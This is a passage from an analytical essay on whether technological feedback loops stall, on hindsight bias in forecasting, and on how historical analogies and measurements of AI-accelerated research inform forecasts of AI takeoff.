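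The record is strong evidence that scaling worked but much weaker evidence that it had to, partly because other advances contributed. Steinhardt estimated that, of an 18-point gain on MATH between 2022 and 2023, about 11 points came from a larger model and better use of more data, and 8 from training on worked solutions, minus 1 for using less mathematical text. The gain required OpenAI to release GPT-4 and someone to adapt it to mathematics problems within the year, and he did not think it was obvious, even in hindsight, that both would happen.

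The jump on FrontierMath at the end of 2024 depended on another advance, which the 2020 formula did not cover: OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering. Other companies soon built similar models, so the method would probably have appeared without OpenAI. Kaplan's paper gave readers in 2020 reason to think that larger models would probably keep improving, but no good reason to expect an Olympiad gold medal within about five years. Its formula was equally compatible with slower progress.

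### Which error to correct

Forecasters can underestimate an event's probability and later, through hindsight bias, remember giving it a higher probability than they did. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a 5% chance but now remembers saying 40%, and that the best estimate from the evidence at the time was 20%. Correcting the memory means going back to 5%, but a forecaster who treats 5% as the right answer will repeat the original mistake on the next question. The largest measured errors in AI forecasts since 2021 were underestimates, so someone who stops seeing AI progress as inevitable should not automatically expect less of it.

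Forecasters learn, so adding a fixed amount to every AI forecast would also be a mistake. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a benchmark rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, although a rise from 10% to 20% would have been a closer equivalent. He had corrected both habits by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

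Most of these results concern benchmarks and revenue over a few years. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks does little to show whose view of the next few decades to trust. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart, and it is too early to score either date.

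## What the cases share, how they differ, and how often such loops stall

Nobody knows yet how AI's feedback loop will end, so evidence about endings has to come from the other six cases. The table compares all seven cases, using one measure for each. The last column shows the direction in which most forecasts made at the time were wrong.

| Case | Loop | Measure | How long it ran | Link that weakened | Kind of limit | Forecasts |
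|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales paid for the next generation | Components per chip | About 50 years, to the mid-2010s | Smaller transistors stopped being much cheaper | Physics, cost | Mostly too low |
| Coal, steam and iron | Cheap coal cut the cost of iron and engines, which used more coal | British coal output | About 200 years, to 1913 | Demand for British coal | Cost, demand | Too low on living standards, about right on coal |
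| Internet | Users attracted services, which attracted users | US backbone traffic | Tenfold yearly growth for two years, slower growth since | One-off boost from browsers and flat-rate pricing | Demand | Investors' too high |
| Aircraft | Orders and fares paid for faster designs | Airliner cruising speed | About 25 years, to 1958 | Customers' willingness to pay for speed | Cost, physics, regulation | Too high |
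| Nuclear power | Orders would cut costs and bring more orders | Reactor orders | About 10 years, to 1974 | Experience didn't make plants cheaper | Cost, demand, regulation | Too high |
| World population | More people had more ideas, which fed more people | Yearly growth rate | Millennia, to the 1960s | Richer parents had fewer children | Choice | Missed both ways |
| AI | Better models attract money for the next | Benchmark scores | Since about 2020, still running | None so far | Unknown | Mostly too low |

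None of these loops ended because of physics alone. Engineers could have built faster airliners and more reactors, and parents could have had more children. The loops usually failed in the return half, where an advance has to bring in the money or people for the next one. Chips are the main exception, because shrinking transistors also became much harder. The column on limits involves some judgment, though. For example, heat at Mach 3 is a physical problem, but for an airline it is also a financial one because of the price of titanium.

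Forecasts seem to have been too low for loops that kept going and too high for loops that stalled. Much of this follows from the definition of a stall, which requires that people had expected growth to continue. To find out whether forecasters tend to predict too much or too little growth overall, we need a sample chosen without regard to outcome.

### Two patterns in the cases

When one measure stalls, another often keeps improving. Processor clock speeds levelled off while the number of cores rose, and airliners became safer and more efficient after they stopped getting faster. Even after American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors, their reactors went from producing about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 to 88% in 2000.

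This pattern is weaker than it looks, because a historian can search through many measures. Suppose a technology has ten other measures, and each has a 30% chance of improving quickly in a given decade, whatever happens to the stalled one. The chance that at least one will improve quickly is 97%. Stronger evidence would show that money or effort moved from the stalled measure to the improving one. Chip designers did turn from clock speed to extra cores, and aircraft makers from speed to size and fuel economy. It is much harder to argue that flying became safer because planes had stopped getting faster.

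A flat stretch can also be a pause. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records from two electronic component distributors. They tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached on each of 29 technical specifications, and counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. About 78% of the bursts of advance lasted one year. They also cite earlier work by Sood and Tellis on 14 technologies, whose performance rose in steps separated by long flat intervals.

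Rare jumps at random times would also mostly last one year, so the 78% is weak evidence about the cause. M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasting test is more useful. For 204 specifications, they found that adding data on product mix and competition between manufacturers didn't improve forecasts of the next advance. An engineer working during one of these plateaus would have found little in the catalogues to show whether progress would resume.

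People also explain stalls as inevitable as readily as they do successes. One test is whether the cause they give was also present where growth continued. The cost of a chip factory rose by about 19% a year under Rock's law, and firms kept building because each new factory also brought in much more revenue, so they could pay for it. The cost of an American nuclear plant rose by about 24% a year between those finished in 1972 and those finished in 1976, and writers often give this as the reason orders had to stop. But since chipmakers kept building despite rising costs, such costs can't have made the nuclear stall inevitable on their own.

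Even after the measure had turned, informed people could not always tell that growth was stalling. Montgomery and Quirk could not tell in 1978 whether the slump in reactor orders would last, and in 1970 Preston saw no way for demographers to slow population growth that was already slowing. These stalls were hard to foresee, but that doesn't mean anyone could have prevented them. In some cases a slowdown was certain, since internet traffic could not have doubled every 100 days for long and no population can become infinite. Hindsight probably distorts our sense of when growth had to slow more than our sense that it had to slow eventually. Tankwa (2026) similarly warns, in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, that careless users can turn S-curves into "stories of inevitability".

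### What larger samples show

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law, also called the learning curve, performed best. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well because the two laws are nearly equivalent when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did in almost every case.

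The errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error rose at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected their forecast for home solar power to be off by a factor of about two in 2020 and more than five in 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simpler method on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that each year's cost equals last year's plus a steady change plus a random shock. They estimated the trend from only five yearly changes, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In this model the expected squared error is proportional to

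τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that pile up over time, and the second from having misjudged the trend at the start. With m = 5, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. With m = 16, it is about four times and six and a half times as large.

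The actual squared errors were about twice what this model predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the record well at nearly every horizon. They found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. This is mild evidence that trends fade, but few of the records were long enough to test it.

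They also forecast the price of solar panels, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. Their middle estimate for 2030 was about 15 cents, with a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013. By 2024, manufacturers were already selling them for around 10 cents.

A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirmed that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate than Moore's. Their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the two laws adds very little support to a forecast.

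Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied adoption instead of cost. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, they fitted S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. But a forecaster at the time would not have known that the technology was at 5%. For solar power, which is still growing, the same method gives a 90% range for 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold difference.

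### Technologies that never enter the databases

Nagy and colleagues chose technologies by the availability of data. Each needed at least ten years of both cost and production figures with no gaps, so a product whose makers gave up after six years could not qualify. Technologies that never reached the market were also excluded, because they have no price. The database had too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially to test Wright's law properly against Moore's, and those cases matter most for studying stalls. Because it records unit costs, it also leaves out measures like airliner speed.

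Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. One of the 13 was American nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. They explain that they wanted to study improving technologies, which is reasonable, but they selected them using the whole record, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. M'Hamdi and Jeong similarly excluded 185 of their 907 candidate measures for improving by less than about 40%. In both samples, roughly a fifth of the candidates showed little or no improvement.

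These omissions are a bigger problem for estimates of how often technologies improve than for the error estimates, because the researchers had removed most of the technologies that didn't improve. The omissions don't necessarily make the error estimates wrong. The price of crude oil, for example, has no clear trend, and a method that predicts no trend may do well on it.

The S-curve sample also hides stalls of the kind studied here. They look like completed S-curves because the data contain no record of what people had expected. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), the thesis behind the work on 120 technologies, describes how the sample shrank from 339. Wagenvoort cut off periods of decline, removed some points distorted by war, and excluded 74 technologies that had not passed 80% of their estimated ceilings. Nuclear electricity passed the 80% test. Each ceiling is where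 the technology itself levelled off, so one that stopped at a tenth of what everyone had expected still counts as mature.

Wagenvoort acknowledges a bias towards successful technologies and warns that forecasts for other technologies could be less accurate. Repeating the analysis with 154 technologies gave similar results, but all 154 had also passed the 80% test.

### Jumps and old forecasts

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts finished a survey of 37 technological trends, looking for sudden jumps. It found ten events that each clearly added more progress on some measure than another century of the old trend would have. One was the George Washington Bridge, which in 1931 nearly doubled the record span for a suspension bridge. The survey is good evidence that progress can suddenly exceed a trend. It can't supply a base rate for jumps, because the researchers sought out trends where they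 suspected a jump. It also wasn't designed to count stalls.

Carie Mullins, an analyst who has led several reviews of old technology forecasts, started with past predictions instead of technologies that had succeeded. In a 2013 paper, Mullins and three colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long an event would take to happen. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were relatively good at predicting whether something would happen but worse at predicting when.

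If the balance between early and late forecasts holds generally, it is a good reason not to apply the same correction to every technology. But many old forecasts were so vague that reviewers who already knew the outcomes had to decide what the forecasts meant. Most also lacked probabilities, so nobody can check whether the forecasters were overconfident.

### How the sample changes the base rate

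Suppose a forecaster remembers five feedback loops that ran for a long time and none that stalled. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next loop a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of running for a long time. If the forecaster then recalls three loops that stalled, the same rule lowers the estimate to 6/10, or 60%, though the technologies have not changed.

People forget dull successes as well as failures. Few histories mention the falling cost of polystyrene or titanium sponge, but both are among the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept from a set of 66 because their costs fell significantly. From those counts, Laplace's rule gives a 79% chance that the next technology's cost will fall significantly. A significant fall is much easier to achieve than a sustained feedback loop, since some of the 53 improved by only 1% or 2% a year.

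The choice of measure matters just as much. On a generous count, only two of the six older cases in the table stalled, aircraft speed and nuclear power. The other four count as successes because components per chip, coal output, internet traffic and total population all kept growing for a long time. The estimated chance that the next loop will run for long is then 5/8, or 63%. On a stricter count, the measure for chips is processor clock speed, and the measure for internet traffic and population is the percentage growth rate. People had expected all three trends to continue, but they didn't. That leaves coal as the only success and lowers the estimate to 2/8, or 25%. An author who picks the measures after seeing the results can get almost any answer between those two.

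### A fairer procedure

A better estimate would start with loops chosen by how they looked early on. A historian could pick a year, such as 1965, and list every technology that a fixed set of trade journals and government reports from that year described as growing fast and helping to pay for its own growth. The same sources would supply the measure of growth and the rate people expected. Before looking at any later figures, the historian would choose a follow-up period of perhaps twenty years and define a stall, for instance as ten years of growth at less than half the expected rate.

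Even familiar cases are harder to classify under these rules. American reactor builders roughly met the forecast of 1962 but fell far short of those made in 1974, so nuclear power would probably count as a success if the study started in 1962 and as a stall if it started in 1974. Chips would be a close call for a 1965 forecast that extended Moore's yearly doubling to 1985, because the slowdown to a doubling every two years would have put growth at almost exactly half the expected rate. A study would need to use several starting years and report how the answer changed between them.

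Journals also select what they cover, and they favor novelty. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) scored the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review* and called the magazine's forecasts poor. The editors chose before they knew the outcomes, so hindsight did not affect the selection. But many of their picks came straight from the laboratory, so the failures are better evidence of how often new science fails to reach the market than of how often an established loop stalls.

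Some loops would still be running at the end of the study, and the historian could record only that they had lasted at least that long. AI forecasters have the same difficulty. The experts consulted for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) put checking partly unresolved forecasts among their highest priorities.

The result would still be imprecise. If 15 of 30 loops stalled, the 95% range for the true share would run from about 32% to 68%. That range assumes the loops are independent, which they would not be, because a single event such as the 1973 oil crisis can hurt both reactors and supersonic airliners. None of the studies above has applied this procedure to feedback loops, so any precise figure for how often they stall is a guess.

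### Many routes or small accidents

Without a good base rate, people fall back on general arguments about how technology develops. Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics tend to find one obstacle and stop, although a technology fails only if every approach to it fails. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme pursued several methods at once for this reason. Branwen adds that a long exponential may be a stack of S-curves, as when transistors took over from vacuum tubes, which were bound to stop shrinking.

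If five independent methods each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 67%, and with ten methods it is 89%. But methods often depend on the same thing. If all five also need a buyer, and the chance of finding one is 50%, the chance of success falls to 34%, and no number of extra methods can raise it above 50%. Apollo and the Manhattan Project had governments that would pay for almost anything, while airlines in 1971 and American utilities in 1975 had no such backing.

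Branwen accepts that some obstacles are real. A law of physics can rule out a goal, and a process may include a step that only one known method can perform. The argument is mainly about whether something will ever happen. Branwen calls twenty years "a minor error of timing" in the grand scheme of things, but a forecaster estimating how long a loop will keep its pace can't ignore an error of that size.

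The economist Brian Arthur argued that small accidents matter in a 1989 paper on lock-in, the idea that Cowan applied to reactors. In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time, and half naturally prefer technology A and half B. Once one technology has a large enough lead, every later customer chooses it.

Suppose a design wins once it leads by ten customers. If customers' preferences are evenly split, A and B are equally likely to win, and the contest lasts 100 customers on average. If 55% of customers prefer A, B still wins 12% of the time, only because of the order in which people arrive. If the required lead is 20, B's chance falls below 2%. A stronger feedback loop needs a smaller lead, so accidents may have the most influence over which design wins in the loops that grow fastest.

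Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, replied that there are few good examples of inferior technologies winning. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat the faster Dvorak layout because typists already knew QWERTY. In 1990 they showed that much of the evidence for Dvorak came from a poorly controlled US Navy study that may have involved August Dvorak himself. A government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak.

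In a 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separated two complaints that people often combine. People may regret a choice because of something they learned later, or they may have made a choice they could have known was wrong and profitably avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis thought only the second was a market failure, and found little sign of it. The distinction helps guard against hindsight bias. Someone who blames engineers in the 1950s for choosing the light-water reactor, because of costs that appeared in the 1970s, has shown only that the choice was regrettable. However, their standard of proof is very hard to meet when, as with reactors, nobody developed the alternatives far enough to compare them.

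The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Because there are many routes to a worldwide network or a cheap switch, people will probably get one in some form, but accidents can still determine whose protocol or which reactor they use. Neither argument establishes how long the loop will last. When vacuum tubes reached their limit, customers still wanted smaller and cheaper electronics, so engineers had a reason to look for another route. More ways of building a Mach 4 airliner would have made little difference if airlines didn't want to buy one.

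## How these histories are used in forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasters of AI takeoff use the history of technology in two main ways. Some extend a past curve or look at how similar changes turned out. Others use old records to estimate one quantity, such as how much research each improvement takes, and put it into a model of AI improving AI. The same data can lead to very different forecasts. Chips improved at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades, so extending the curve predicts that this rate will continue. But if chips could have done the research themselves, the same record implies that progress would have accelerated sharply.

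### Curves that continue and curves that level off

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relies on history more than almost anyone else in this debate. Fisher and Severini describe how he went from Moore's law to a "Law of Accelerating Returns". He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But because each technology builds on earlier ones, he expects a series of ever steeper S-curves that together keep growth exponential. He traces this pattern from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through brains and tools, to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

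The argument's weak step is assuming that a successor always arrives on time. Suppose each technology improves 100-fold over 20 years and then stops. If the next one takes over at once, the combined curve grows by 26% a year. If every successor is ten years late, it grows by 17% a year, and if one never comes, growth ends. Airlines moved from propellers to jets but had no use for rockets, even though rockets flew much faster. Past successions are poor evidence of how often a successor fails to appear, because whoever compiles them chooses each technology already knowing that it took over from the one before.

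Theodore Modis, whose forecast of internet use proved too low, supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, so Kurzweil may be looking at the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. That is a fair description of the dispute, but past data can't settle it because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Fisher and Severini add that an S-curve suits a percentage of the population, which can't exceed 100. The history of all technology has no obvious ceiling, so fitting an S-curve to it assumes the limit that Modis wants to demonstrate.

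In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of either kind of curve. Fisher and Severini suspect that Kurzweil's view of history still influenced the people surveyed, about 68% of whom came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. This is plausible, but they have no evidence of how respondents reached their answers. They also quote a 2007 remark that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil, which counts against their suspicion.

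### Which past cases count

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether AI could keep improving itself until it far surpassed people, and lists historical records that seem relevant but support different answers. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating. But a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power, because its algorithms were better. Scientists published exponentially more papers, but it is doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step before it.

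Yudkowsky concludes that no single law of growth covers these cases, and that a forecaster can't assume AI's growth curve will be a random draw from them. Each record describes a particular process. A good causal model should fit all of the records, and could then be applied to AI.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi predicted from the physics that after the next twelve inches the count would keep climbing, although anyone extending the earlier pattern would have expected it to level off again. It did keep climbing, doubling every two minutes. Yudkowsky says that AI needn't resemble a reactor. The example shows only that a process can change its behaviour when an underlying quantity passes a threshold.

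Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law kept the same slope after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought they should break the trend. If engineers of constant speed double computing speed in 18 months, engineers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third, so computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, but thinks progress would accelerate.

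Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, preferred an outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. He forecast another jump in economic growth based on four earlier ones, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He also warned that new theoretical concepts are far too easy to invent, and that people should first test them on familiar problems.

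Yudkowsky replied with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a trend which depends on how people behave may fail once their behaviour changes. American economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. When the central bank tried to use this pattern, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern shifted. Yudkowsky applied the argument to Moore's law, which depended on engineers with human brains.

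Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes the outside view finds a different set of similar cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone online chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had a success rate of zero. This is a strong objection to Hanson's precise doubling times, which come from four events over 600 million years. But Hanson's warning also applies to Yudkowsky, who admits that the causal model made only vague predictions. Fitting a model to chess, evolution and chips is an easy test when its author already knows the results.

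### Estimating the returns to research

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, use history more narrowly. They describe three loops. AI improves its own software in the first, designs better chips in the second, and builds more chips with the help of robots in the third. They base the delay in each loop on how long the work takes now: about three months to train a leading model, many months to bring a new chip design into production, and years to build a factory.

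They use past data to estimate whether each loop would speed up after AI had taken over the work. To do this, they estimate how many times output doubles when research input doubles. If the number is more than one, each round of improvement supplies more than enough extra research for the next, and progress accelerates. Their preferred estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, it is about 5, before allowing for the factories and equipment that research also needed.

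These estimates convert into the returns exponent p from dA/dt = cA^p. Call the number of output doublings s. If twice the research effort makes progress twice as fast, and AI's research effort grows in proportion to its level, then

p = 2 − 1/s

| Estimate | s | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software, low | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long |
| AI software, preferred | 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% shorter |
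| AI software, high | 3.6 | 1.72 | 39% shorter |
| Chips | 5 | 1.8 | 43% shorter |

The estimate for chips agrees with the exponent of about 0.8 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for a constant research workforce. If the workforce grows in step with the chips, the exponent rises by 1. Forethought gives only about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate, which is sensible because the range runs from a rapid stall to a rapid explosion. That estimate also excludes regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance is lower.

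In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses some of the same history to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that chips are running into physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

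The argument about ideas is weaker than it looks. Doubling chip density came to require 18 times as many researchers as it once had, but density rose by a factor of millions. If research capacity had grown as fast as chip density, it would have far more than offset the rising difficulty. The chess argument depends on the rating scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad's argument about slow steps is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the history of either chips or chess.

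### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal despite their enormous effects. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the slow adaptation of people and organizations. They expect the main effects of AI to take decades. In their best historical example, factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until they redesigned whole buildings around it.

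Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, points out that few people foresaw AI companions, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies. The critic is right that these are separate claims. For example, a hospital may take twenty years to reorganize around AI while the company that made the AI reorganizes its research in one year.

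The history of factories is therefore good evidence about the wider economy but weak evidence about the software feedback loop, whose first users are the people who build the models. It still matters indirectly to that loop, because AI companies need revenue from customers to pay for computing power. So far, that revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

### Which arguments survive without the analogies

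An analogy uses the record of one technology to forecast another. The table shows what each argument would lose without such analogies.

| Forecaster | Analogy | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Successive technologies kept growth exponential | Very little |
| Modis | Growth under competition followed S-curves | Growth must meet some limit, at an unknown date |
| Hanson | Farming and industry sped up growth | Companies could copy workers who exist as software |
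| Yudkowsky | Evolution, chess and chips rule out some models | AI could improve its own speed and design, at an unknown pace |
| Forethought | Chip research had high returns | The three loops, their delays and the estimate for AI software |
| Thorstad | Research became less productive in other fields | Slow steps and physical limits could hold AI back |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Factories were slow to benefit from electricity | Organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous |

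Forethought's software estimate remains usable after accounting for hindsight bias because it is based on AI's own past, though it assumes that returns measured with human researchers would hold for machines. Most of the other arguments still support a mechanism, but they no longer support specific dates or speeds.

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is less technical than it looks, and depends on whether machines can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether new ideas will outpace the obstacles to growth. On the last question, they describe three possible worlds, in which obstacles grow faster than innovations, at the same rate, or more slowly, corresponding roughly to a returns exponent below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. They say that scientific proof can't settle such questions. Researchers can now measure parts of the software loop, so that claim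 goes too far there, though it was reasonable for forecasts of the distant future.

### How a small bias changes a long forecast

Suppose an AI feedback loop must get through ten doublings before it produces a takeoff. If each has a 98% chance of arriving on schedule, the chance that all ten do is 82%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten do falls to 35%. Few people could tell from experience whether a past doubling of chip density had been 90% or 98% likely. Someone who knows that it happened will tend to pick the higher figure, and the error compounds with each doubling.

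In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that readers gave it. If hindsight affects forecasts by the same amount, a 90% estimate for each doubling becomes about 95%, and the estimate for ten doublings in a row rises from 35% to 58%. A forecaster who wrongly concludes from stalled technologies that stalling was inevitable makes the reverse mistake. If the true chance of each doubling is 90% and the forecaster thinks it is 80%, the estimate for ten falls from 35% to 11%.

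Real doublings aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether a loop is strong, with a 98% chance of each doubling, or weak, with an 82% chance, and thinks both equally likely. The first doubling has a 90% chance, and the chance of all ten is 48%, compared with 35% if each had an independent 90% chance. After five successful doublings, the forecaster should think the loop 71% likely to be strong. A record of success is then a reason for confidence, provided the forecaster did not pick the loop because of that record.

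Engineers can also find ways around obstacles. If they do so for half of the doublings that would otherwise fail, the chance of each doubling rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of all ten rises from 35% to 60%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) show how much these objections matter. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they used ten steps to estimate the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor by 2043.

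| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
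| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They concede that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that they kept the steps general enough to cover many routes and that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they expected a world that already had the algorithms to build factories much faster, but also to face a greater risk of war.

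Those precautions are sensible, but the total is still very sensitive to the estimate for each step. If people found a way around half of the failures at every step, the total would rise thirtyfold, to 12%, which is within the range of roughly 10% to 45% held by the judges of the contest for which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper. Some estimates would have to change a lot. For example, the chance of running AI for less than $25 an hour would rise from 16% to 58%. Still, Tetlock and Lebow's experiments give a reason to expect that people who list obstacles separately will overestimate their combined probability. The paper also requires more than a software takeoff would, since AI could transform AI research without cheap robots.

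### Measurements from inside AI companies

Data on AI research itself may now be more useful than any comparison with chips or aircraft. The most ambitious study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

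The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that percentage properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

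Even if the pace exactly doubled, the returns exponent could be above or below 1. Forethought explains that progress should jump when AI first takes over research, and may slow afterwards if the loop is weak. METR's comparison gives only two speeds, one for each period. To see whether the loop is accelerating, researchers would need to know whether the pace keeps rising as models improve, and how much of any rise comes from extra people and computing power. The exponent also depends on whether one index point represents the same percentage improvement at every level.

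In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, treats a model's capability as the product of its algorithms and its training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Progress in algorithms depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments hasn't sped up, research labour must have become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

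Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding acceleration means an exponent above 1, so the extrapolation assumes a strong feedback loop. It shows how much would follow from such a loop but isn't evidence that the loop is strong. The loop's strength depends on how much research the better algorithms took and on whether the next improvement will take more.

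Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labour must become 5.3 times as productive to make progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing power. If computing power rises by the same factor as labour productivity, a 2.5-fold increase in each is enough. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli calculates that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below half. The extra computing power may still be part of a feedback loop, because useful models help to pay for it. But that loop depends on budgets and chip factories, which can't expand as quickly as software.

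In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

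These are success rates on tasks that people chose to hand over, so they don't measure how much faster research became. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and each had an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish it alone about 2% of the time. A person who fixes each failure could still save a lot of time. In September, OpenAI had warned that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures. To estimate the returns exponent from these measures, OpenAI would also need to show how much models improve per unit of completed research.

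### When the product does the research

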